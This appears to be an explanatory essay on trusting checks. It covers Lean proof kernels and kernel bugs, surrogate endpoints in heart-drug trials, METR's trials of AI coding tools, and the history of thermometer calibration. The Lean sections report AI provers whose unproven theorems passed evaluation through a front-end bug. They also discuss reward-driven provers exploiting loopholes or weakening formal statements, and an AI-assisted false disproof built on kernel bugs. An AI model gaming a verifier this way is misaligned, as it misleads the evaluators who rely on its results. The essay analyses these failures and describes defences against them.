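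Faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. But provers' scores fell when researchers repaired statements in the benchmark ProofNet that had been too weak. SWE-bench's tests, which serve as partial specifications of working code, had the same two kinds of fault.

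Weak statements also turn up in research. An AI system called Aristotle resolved problem 124, one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, by proving a formal version weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

Sometimes the statement checked in Lean is accurate but isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

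A Lean check may also leave the written argument unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, does not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. That is no reason to doubt the theorem, because any proof of the right statement that Lean accepts is enough. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper needs some other reason to believe that step.

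### A theorem that never reached the kernel

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is an AI system trained to write Lean proofs. At least three of the proofs its developers claimed, one from the benchmark miniF2F and two from PutnamBench, were not proofs. Each used `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a useful next step. When the search fails, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder and normally prints a warning. In these three cases, the code also contained a particular kind of type error. Because of a bug in Lean's front end, the error made Lean abandon the theorem before sending it to the kernel, without printing the warning or an error message.

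The evaluation had taken the absence of reported problems as success. The kernel had no part in this false positive, and Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. Evaluators can guard against similar errors by having Lean list the axioms behind each theorem, since a placeholder or a missing theorem shows up in the list. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof of the theorem that exploits a string-handling function outside the kernel, and the same check exposes it.

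Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward, but three proofs are thin evidence for a claim about every loophole. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Both can be true, because a system can find a trick by chance and training can then reinforce it, without the system looking for bugs.

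### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A bug in the kernel itself is more serious. The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

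De Moura (2026), who heads Lean's development, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof depended on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel has to check each new kind of data that a user defines. For some nested definitions, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees, it builds a simplified copy and checks that. The copy left out any parameter that the definition never used, so the kernel didn't check it. Someone could put a malformed expression in that parameter and use it to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method would have "proved" the Collatz conjecture just as easily.

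Nanoda did check that parameter, but Kumar's copy was a week out of date and had a different bug, in the code that extracts one component from a larger structure. This older version wrongly accepted the hidden expression. The bug had already been reported and fixed, so the current version would have rejected the disproof.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers proposed a fix within an hour, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. Another kernel bug had needed a fix six days earlier, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Patrick Hulin had found that bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

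De Moura concludes that checking proofs with independent kernels still works, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each kernel, but that users need current versions of both. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part, so its agreement with the official kernel would not have been further evidence that the proof was valid.

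Two unrelated bugs are unlikely to affect the same honest proof by accident, but someone who knows about both can write a proof that combines them. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Agreement between kernels therefore protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate deception, especially if one kernel is out of date.

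### More kernels or smaller ones?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), a creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the incident. He objects that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and its relative HOL Light start from a few basic principles and derive recursive data types from them, outside the kernel. A mistake in that derivation can make a proof fail, but it can't create a contradiction. These systems also don't need to store complete proofs, because their software lets only the kernel's own functions create a theorem.

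Lean stores complete proofs partly so that other kernels can recheck them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed.

Two days later, de Moura reported evidence against that view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes turned up in deliberate searches, not in proofs that anyone was relying on, but a future false proof could exploit mistakes of this sort. Paulson's case for a smaller kernel still holds, since fewer rules leave fewer places for bugs. The two remedies can also be used together.

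Lean's developers have since added more kernels, and proofs about them. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four extra kernels. One of them is con-leche, the checker that people used on the Riemann hypothesis. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent if a certain version of set theory is. Con-leche is fast enough for routine use, and takes about 100 seconds to check the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main library.

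The official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, even though doubts about that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. This circularity is less damaging than it looks, because a bug in the official kernel would matter only if the consistency proof depended on it, and other kernels can check that proof too. The assumption about set theory can't be removed altogether, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

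The compiler that translates con-leche into machine code could also have bugs. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to produce con-ron, a version in another programming language, and to prove that it follows the same checking procedure. A compiler bug that affects one version is unlikely to affect the other.

### What people still have to check

The regress argument's fourth premise was that only a better outcome check can give someone a reason to trust a check. Kernels are a good counterexample. People trust them because they can read the code, prove things about it and try to break it. A kernel's failure is also easy to recognise, unlike a reward model's failure when it overrates an essay. When Gopinathan got the kernel to accept a contradiction, he showed that it was wrong, and he didn't need a more accurate kernel or a panel of experts to confirm it.

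A person still has to judge whether the statement is the right one, and how hard that is depends on the theorem. Any mathematician who knows Lean can spot the error in the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is at the other extreme. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it. According to Xena, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

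Xena describes the proof's existence as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for many possible errors. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and still provable. A reader can therefore focus on checking whether any definition is too broad, which is easier than checking everything.

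Language models can help with the reading, but they can't replace it yet. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested them as auditors on 92 problems. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so someone still had to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

If an AI system is rewarded for proving statements it translated itself, training can favour translations that are easy to prove, which moves the exploit from the proof to the statement. Developers can prevent this by having people write and review the formal statement before the search for a proof begins. Reviewers can still miss a weakness in the statement, as Aristotle's solution to Erdős's problem shows, but once someone notices it, they can correct the statement and run the same kernel again.

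## Real-world outcomes: trials of heart drugs and of AI coding tools

Nobody can prove that a medical treatment is good the way a kernel can confirm a proof. For most work, the obvious final check is what happens when people use it. If a drug keeps patients alive, nobody needs a further test to confirm that being alive is good, so the regress of proxies would seem to stop there. Two randomised trials, one of heart drugs in the 1980s and one of AI coding tools in 2025, help show how far that is true. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or tasks get the treatment, so any other difference between the groups is due to chance.

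### Extra heartbeats as a sign of danger

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats, in which the heart's lower chambers contract too early. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, note that patients with more of these beats died at about four times the rate of those with fewer. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively. Many doctors concluded that the drugs must also prevent deaths, although earlier trials of such drugs had not shown this. More than 250,000 Americans a year were taking the two drugs, according to Fleming and Powers in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (2012).

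Doctors could not settle the question by watching their own patients. Even if patients whose extra heartbeats stopped on a drug lived longer, the drug might not be the reason. Sensible Medicine's *Most Important*, a physician's essay, raises the possibility that a good response identified people who were likelier to survive anyway.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987, was designed to separate these explanations. Patients first tried one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) until one of them cut their extra beats by at least 80%. Those who responded were then randomly assigned either the drug that had worked or an identical-looking placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients responded to a drug and entered this second stage. Everyone who received a drug in the main comparison had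 therefore already passed the easier check, a reduction in extra beats.

On the advice of an independent safety board, the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after only about 15% of the expected deaths. DeMets and Friedman give the final counts, from a 1991 report, for an average follow-up of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
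| Deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The totals include eight people whom doctors resuscitated, seven of them on a drug. Overall, 8.3% of the drug group and 3.5% of the placebo group died or had a cardiac arrest, or about one extra case for every 21 patients treated. Fleming and Powers say that the drugs tripled the death rate, but counting all deaths, the rate was closer to double that of the placebo group. Trials stopped early because of a striking result also tend to exaggerate its size. Still, it is hard to doubt that the drugs did harm, because chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one of every 10,000 trials.

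These numbers also explain how so many doctors could have missed the harm. Among 20 such patients, on average 1.7 would have died or had an arrest within ten months on the drugs, compared with 0.7 without them. One extra death or arrest among people who had recently had heart attacks would not have looked suspicious.

### How a drug can improve a measure and harm the patient

A drug can affect survival in more than one way. Suppose patients with frequent extra heartbeats have a 4% chance of dying within a year, patients with few have a 2% chance, and a drug moves everyone from the first group to the second. If the drug did nothing else, their risk would fall from 4% to 2%. If it also disturbed the heart in a way that added five percentage points, their risk would rise to 7%, even though they had fewer extra beats.

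Experiments on dogs suggest what that other effect may have been. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, reports that in dogs whose hearts were short of blood, the drug provoked dangerous rhythms at the concentrations doctors aim for in patients. In dogs with healed heart attacks, it did so only at concentrations about 20 times higher. The drug may have been safe for patients in the trial until their hearts' blood supply failed again, but nobody has established that this caused the deaths.

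A measure can mislead even if it predicts survival in both treated and untreated patients. Fleming and Powers describe a trial of a drug that raises hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, in 1,233 people with kidney failure. On both the standard and the high dose, patients with higher hematocrit did better. But the high dose, which raised hematocrit further, also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly by causing blood clots.

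A laboratory measure can also miss a drug's benefit. In children with a rare immune disorder, the drug interferon cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well their cells killed bacteria. Researchers had considered using that laboratory measure as the trial's main result, in which case the drug would have appeared not to work.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers call a proxy for a patient's outcome a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether treatments differ on the measure is also a valid test of whether they differ on the outcome.

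To turn this into something researchers can check, let $x$ be the treatment a patient receives and $S(t)$ the history of the measure up to time $t$. Let $\lambda_T$ be the rate at which the outcome, such as death, strikes patients who have escaped it so far. Prentice's main criterion is

$$\lambda_T\{t;\, S(t),\, x\} = \lambda_T\{t;\, S(t)\}.$$

In words, once a doctor knows the history of the measure, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction. The measure has to capture everything that the treatment does to the outcome. It also has to predict the outcome in the first place:

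$$\lambda_T\{t;\, S(t)\} \neq \lambda_T(t).$$

Prentice also excludes cases in which a treatment changes the measure in ways that exactly cancel out in the average risk.

Extra heartbeats do not meet the main criterion. If they did, the drugs could have affected the risk of death only by changing the number of extra beats. Having fewer extra beats was associated with a lower risk, so the drug group should have had fewer deaths than the placebo group, but the drug group had more deaths.

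The criterion is hard to meet because it rules out any side effect that matters to the outcome. A measure may also meet it for some treatments but not others. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol. Testing the criterion requires data on the outcome itself, which researchers wanted to avoid collecting. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often any measure would qualify.

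Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that the definition may have made people too pessimistic. Fleming and Powers describe supporting evidence from an analysis of randomised trials with 500,000 patients in total, in which a drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well. A measure can therefore be useful without meeting Prentice's criterion exactly. But researchers had to examine each class of drugs separately, and the effect on blood pressure predicted the effect on heart attacks less well and the effect on heart failure poorly.

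A measure that predicts benefit for one drug can also fail to do so for a new one. Lowering cholesterol had predicted benefit for statins. Adding torcetrapib, which works differently, to a statin improved patients' cholesterol further, but more of them died than on a statin alone, possibly because torcetrapib raised their blood pressure.

### Medicine's ladder of checks

Fleming and Powers set out a ranking of outcome measures that Fleming has long used:

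| Level | Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions or survives" | Death, or needing a wheelchair in multiple sclerosis |
| 2 | Validated surrogate, for a given disease and class of treatments | Blood pressure, for several classes of drugs that lower it |
| 3 | Unvalidated surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | Large delays in the growth of some tumours |
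| 4 | Measure known only to reflect biological activity | A blood protein called PSA, in preventing deaths from prostate cancer |

This ladder ranks measures by the evidence behind them, so an expensive scan can rank below a cheap question about pain. A measure's level can also depend on what it is used to predict. In diabetes, a blood-sugar measure called HbA1c is a level 2 surrogate for damage to small blood vessels, but it is a less reliable guide to heart disease. The drug rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c but, according to later trials, increased the risk of heart disease.

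Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs for serious diseases on level 3 evidence if the companies run further trials. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that the agency approved this way between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them (30%) and had failed to show it for 30 (33%). For the other 33 (37%), the effect on survival was still unknown, often because the trials had no comparison group or hadn't run long enough.

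The FDA had meanwhile given regular approval to 51 of the 90 uses. For 26 of those, it relied on surrogates a second time, even though trials had found no survival benefit for 15 of them. The regulator was answering a doubt about one proxy by using another, a regress that usually appears in philosophical arguments.

Most of the drugs could still be useful despite these figures, because a trial can miss a modest benefit and a drug can help patients without lengthening their lives. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found a significant effect on survival in 34 of 102 follow-up trials. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found a benefit. Naci and colleagues estimate that early approval gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life, two thirds of them from three approvals.

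*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. In ordinary care, patients on most of the early-approved drugs studied did better than patients on existing treatments. But three of the four researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and patients were not randomly assigned to treatments. Healthier patients may have been more likely to get the new drugs, the same problem that made doctors' experience with the heart drugs unreliable.

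### A coin flip for each task

METR, which also studied how often maintainers would reject code that passes tests, ran a trial of whether AI tools save programmers time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

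Earlier field studies counted lines of code, code submissions or pull requests, and found increases of 14% to 51% with AI. An AI tool can raise those counts without getting more done, by writing wordier code or leading people to split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining each task before the coin flip and measuring the hours it took.

| Source of estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
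|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The developers made forecasts that correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Like a doctor with one patient, a developer sees each task done only one way, with or without AI, and has to imagine how the other way would have gone.

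METR later gave the 95% confidence interval for the measured 19% slowdown as 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been tiny. On simple averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance these tasks were also somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Adjusting for that reduced the figure to 19%. The figure also relies on hours the developers reported themselves, although Becker and colleagues could compare many of the reports with screen recordings. Other ways of analysing the data also showed a slowdown.

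Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. For example, the developers already knew their large, complex projects well, so the AI had less to contribute, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues did not claim that the result applied to all programmers, and the models they tested are now far out of date.

### When developers refuse the control group

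METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. Among the original developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

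METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI on a task.

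Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and that AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps four of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial, the remaining six take 60 hours without AI and 55 with it, so the trial would show a saving of only about 8%. The coin flip makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

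One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than its estimates show, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" about how much. As the tools improved, it became harder to find people who would work without them, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the trial method as "now unreliable".

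### What the counts left out

Neither trial provided much evidence about people unlike its participants. The *Preliminary report* on the heart drugs said that their effect on other patients was unknown. But according to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025), medical guidelines later discouraged related drugs, even for other kinds of heart disease, without relevant data. The trial didn't show whether doctors were right to be this cautious. The review argues that today's patients also differ from those in the trial, because surgeons had restored the blood supply to the heart in only a minority of the trial's patients. Becker and colleagues likewise warn that developers on small, new projects might have saved time with the same AI tools.

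The heart trial's totals of 63 and 26 deaths also left out some deaths that may have been due to the drugs. They excluded deaths in the first stage, when patients were trying out drugs. More of these patients seemed to die than the investigators had expected, but there was no placebo group to compare them with. When the investigators continued with moricizine alone, they added a placebo group to this stage. In two weeks, 17 people died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo. Earlier, moricizine had looked slightly beneficial in the main comparison, which included only people who had survived their first weeks on a drug.

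Even a count of deaths can be wrong, because some deaths go unreported. When the safety board first looked at the data, in September 1988, the records showed 19 sudden deaths in one group and 3 in the other. The board had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and it let the trial continue. A later search for unreported cases showed that the true counts at that time had been 22 and 10. Only the original figures would have crossed the board's threshold for harm.

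That threshold existed only because the board had asked for it. The investigators designed the trial to detect a benefit and did not consider showing harm one of its main aims.

METR's trials have similar gaps. Becker and colleagues included the time a developer spent revising code after review, but not the reviewer's time or the harm from bugs that surfaced months later, and both may be large. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams used more AI, individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. The data don't come from a randomised trial, so something other than AI may explain part of these increases, but a measure of hours per task would not detect any of them.

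### Death and hours

People who think that real-world outcomes end the regress can accept all of this. They argue that patients want survival itself, not some further thing that it indicates. The first premise of the regress argument, that every outcome check measures a proxy, is therefore false for a count of deaths, at least when the question is whether a drug kills the people who take it. Investigators can miscount, follow people for too short a time or choose the wrong patients, but they can fix those mistakes with better records or another trial, without a more faithful measure than death.

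This reply works best for total deaths. The heart trial's main measure was death from irregular rhythm, which required someone to judge the cause of each death. The reply also depends on what patients want from a drug. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (2026), people interviewed about cancer drugs said that longer survival mattered only if they kept their quality of life, and one asked about still being able to walk, eat and dress. This concern hardly mattered for the heart drugs, because patients with few or no symptoms had little to gain that could offset a higher risk of death.

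Hours per task are a much less direct measure of what people want. Some developers in the first trial found work with AI less tiring, and may reasonably have preferred it even if it was slower. In the second trial, some said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. Saving many hours also doesn't give a company useful software if the work wasn't worth doing.

METR (2026) tried to measure value more directly by surveying 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. A researcher might save days by using AI to build an interactive dashboard that barely helps the project. Value is closer than speed to what employers care about, but METR had to rely on people's own estimates of it. The developers in METR's first trial had misjudged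 even the effect of AI on their hours by about 40 percentage points.

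## Thermometers: trusting an instrument when there is no standard

METR could time its developers with clocks that nobody doubted, but people who wanted to measure temperature around 1700 had no instrument they could trust. By 1900, physicists could detect differences of a hundredth of a degree. The philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructs this progress in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A set of NYU lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduces many of the original measurements.

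### The circle

The maker of a simple thermometer marks the height of the liquid in a tube as 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then divides the space between into equal parts. Those parts represent equal steps of temperature only if the liquid expands evenly. Checking this requires comparing the liquid's volume with the true temperature at several points, and that requires a thermometer already known to be right.

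According to Chang, when people can't observe a quantity $X$ directly, they infer it from something they can observe, $Y$, using a law $X = f(Y)$. But they can't test the law without knowing $X$ in some other way.

The choice of liquid made a large difference. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested the liquids by mixing hot and cold water. He calculated that equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should end up at 50. Converted to Celsius, the mercury thermometer read 48 in this mixture, the alcohol one 42 and the water one 24, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton had a theory that it doesn't, and to settle the matter by measurement they would have needed a thermometer they both trusted.

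### A boiling point that moved

The marks at 0 and 100 needed justifying too. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard. Proposed fixed points included melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear.

To choose among these, people could use a thermoscope, a tube of fluid without a numbered scale, which shows only whether one thing is hotter than another. They had reason to trust it because it mostly agreed with their sense of touch, but they trusted it over touch when the two conflicted. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, while the thermoscope gives a single reading.

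Boiling water was a better fixed point than melting butter, but Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, calls it a myth that pure water always boils at 100°C under normal pressure. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232°C in a glass vessel and 100.000°C in a metal one. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then did not boil until it reached 112.2°C. By 1869 another experimenter had heated water to 200°C without boiling it.

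The boiling point was still useful despite these extremes. Superheated water cools as soon as it starts to boil, and ordinary water in a slightly dirty vessel rarely superheats much. The temperature of steam varied even less. In 1842 François Marcet found that even when boiling water was above 105°C, the steam over it was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. A committee of the Royal Society in London had already recommended using steam at a standard air pressure. Chang writes that fixed points "must be manufactured". Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) explains that scientists had to learn which vessels, pressures and instruments would keep the boiling point stable.

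Scientists were also lucky that ordinary air is full of dust. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam in dust-free air can cool below the temperature at which it usually condenses and remain steam. The steam point had seemed fixed because of the dust, which scientists had relied on for a century without knowing it.

Scientists used thermometers marked at the boiling point to discover that the boiling point varies. Chang explains on his University of Cambridge website that this was possible because ordinary boiling was stable enough to calibrate a thermometer, which scientists could then use to study the unusual cases.

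### Regnault compares like with like

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He required that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. The test assumes only that an object has one temperature at a time, and it needs no theory of heat. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong.

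Regnault set mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass to agree at 0 and 100 degrees, then heated them further. The NYU slides give these readings in °C:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Thermometers filled with air did much better. Regnault varied the density of the air, and the largest gap between readings in one series was 0.29 degrees, near 340°C. *High Temperatures*, a textbook from the early twentieth century, describes another comparison in which he nearly doubled the starting pressure and the readings near 324°C differed by only 0.13 degrees. Air expands about 20 times as much as mercury for the same warming, so the expansion of the glass matters much less. Regnault decided to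 use only air thermometers above 100°C.

Regnault had not shown that air expands evenly. His test could rule out a type of thermometer, but it couldn't show that a type that passed was accurate. A thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide read 317.73 when an air thermometer read 320.68. If sulphur dioxide thermometers had agreed with each other as well as air thermometers did, he would have had two acceptable types about three degrees apart and no way to choose between them.

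The test also can't detect differences smaller than the measurement error. Regnault found that air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers agreed to within 0.2 degrees, which he took to be his margin of error, and concluded that any of these gases would do. Decades later, Pierre Chappuis used more precise equipment and found that thermometers filled with hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide differed systematically, by up to a few hundredths of a degree between 0 and 100°C.

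Although mercury thermometers had failed as a general standard, Regnault used them inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate. The tubes held little air, and mercury thermometers disagreed only slightly at the temperatures found there, so their errors hardly affected the final reading.

### Correcting a thermometer with its own readings

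In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without mentioning any particular substance. His definition used an imaginary engine that runs without friction or wasted heat. If the engine takes in heat $Q_1$ at temperature $T_1$ and gives out heat $Q_2$ at temperature $T_2$, then

$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

Nobody can build this engine, but a thermometer using an ideal gas, whose expansion follows a simple law exactly, would give the same temperature. Thomson and James Joule therefore measured how far real gases depart from the ideal. They forced gas through a narrow opening, which cools air slightly but would not change the temperature of an ideal gas. They used the amount of cooling to calculate corrections for the air thermometer. According to the NYU slides, the air thermometer read 0.04 degrees too high at 40°C and 0.41 degrees too low at 300°C.

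These corrections depend on the true temperature, which is what the thermometer was supposed to measure. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this by repeated approximation. They wrote the law for a real gas as

$$pv = (1 - \varphi)RT, \qquad \varphi = 0.001173\,\frac{p}{p_0}\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^3,$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $v$ the volume, $R$ a constant, $p_0$ normal air pressure and $T_0$ the temperature of melting ice. The small number $\varphi$ describes how far air departs from an ideal gas. To calculate it, one first uses the uncorrected thermometer reading for $T$, then corrects the thermometer, and then repeats the calculation with the corrected reading.

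This works because $\varphi$ is tiny. Suppose the uncorrected thermometer is wrong by 0.4 degrees at 300°C, where $T$ is about 573 degrees above absolute zero. That changes $\varphi$ by about 0.2%, and since $\varphi$ is only 0.000127 at this temperature, the corrected reading changes by about 0.00015 degrees. One round of correction therefore reduces the original error by a factor of more than 2,000. Repeating the calculation, however many times, doesn't remove errors in the formula itself, including any error in the number 0.001173, which came from Joule and Thomson's experiments.

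Physicists could look for such errors by comparing gases. On Thomson's scale, ice should melt at the same temperature whichever gas they use to calculate it. *High Temperatures* reports that before correction, air gave 272.43 degrees above absolute zero and carbon dioxide gave 268.47. After correction, air gave 273.27 and carbon dioxide gave either 274.83 or 273.48, depending on whose measurements of the cooling they used. The correction moved hydrogen's value the wrong way, from 273.08 to 272.8. But by 1908 several scientists using better data had calculated values between 273.11 and 273.17, close to the modern value of 273.15.

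### Progress without the true value

Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. People begin with a standard they know or suspect is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use that to correct the first. Touch led to thermoscopes, thermoscopes to numbered thermometers, and those to Thomson's scale. At each stage, people could correct something they had relied on earlier. Chang compares this to looking through his scratched glasses, which still let him see well enough to find the scratches.

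Scientists can't judge whether a new standard is better by comparing it with the truth, because they don't know the truth. Chang writes that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion", but scientists can use other criteria. Consistency improved when Regnault replaced mercury with air, and precision improved when Chappuis detected differences that Regnault could not. Scope improved when Claude Pouillet built an air thermometer from platinum, which could measure temperatures far above mercury's boiling point. A new standard also has to agree with the old one in most ordinary cases, or people would have no reason to think it measures the same thing.

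All of these could improve while every instrument shared the same error. *High Temperatures* describes how Jaquerod and Perrot measured the melting point of gold with five gases in a silica bulb. The results agreed to within one degree, from 1066.5 to 1067.5°C, but all five were two to three degrees above the modern value of 1064.18°C, perhaps because of a shared factor such as the bulb or the furnace. Comparing the gases could not have revealed this error, so physicists needed measurements with different equipment.

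### The experimenter's regress

Early users of thermometers could feel heat and see water boil. The physicist Joseph Weber had less to check his instruments against when he reported in the late 1960s that large metal bars in his laboratory had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. Six other experiments failed to detect any.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began studying this field in 1972, thought that the six failures could not settle the dispute on their own. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) explains that experiments take skills that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has done one properly is that it gives the right result. But the physicists disagreed about what the right result was. If the waves were there, Weber had a good detector and his critics had bad ones, and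 if not, it was the other way round. Collins calls this circle, in which physicists need a good detector to find the right result and need the right result to recognize a good detector, the experimenter's regress. In his account, physicists rejected Weber's claims partly because certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments had been competent.

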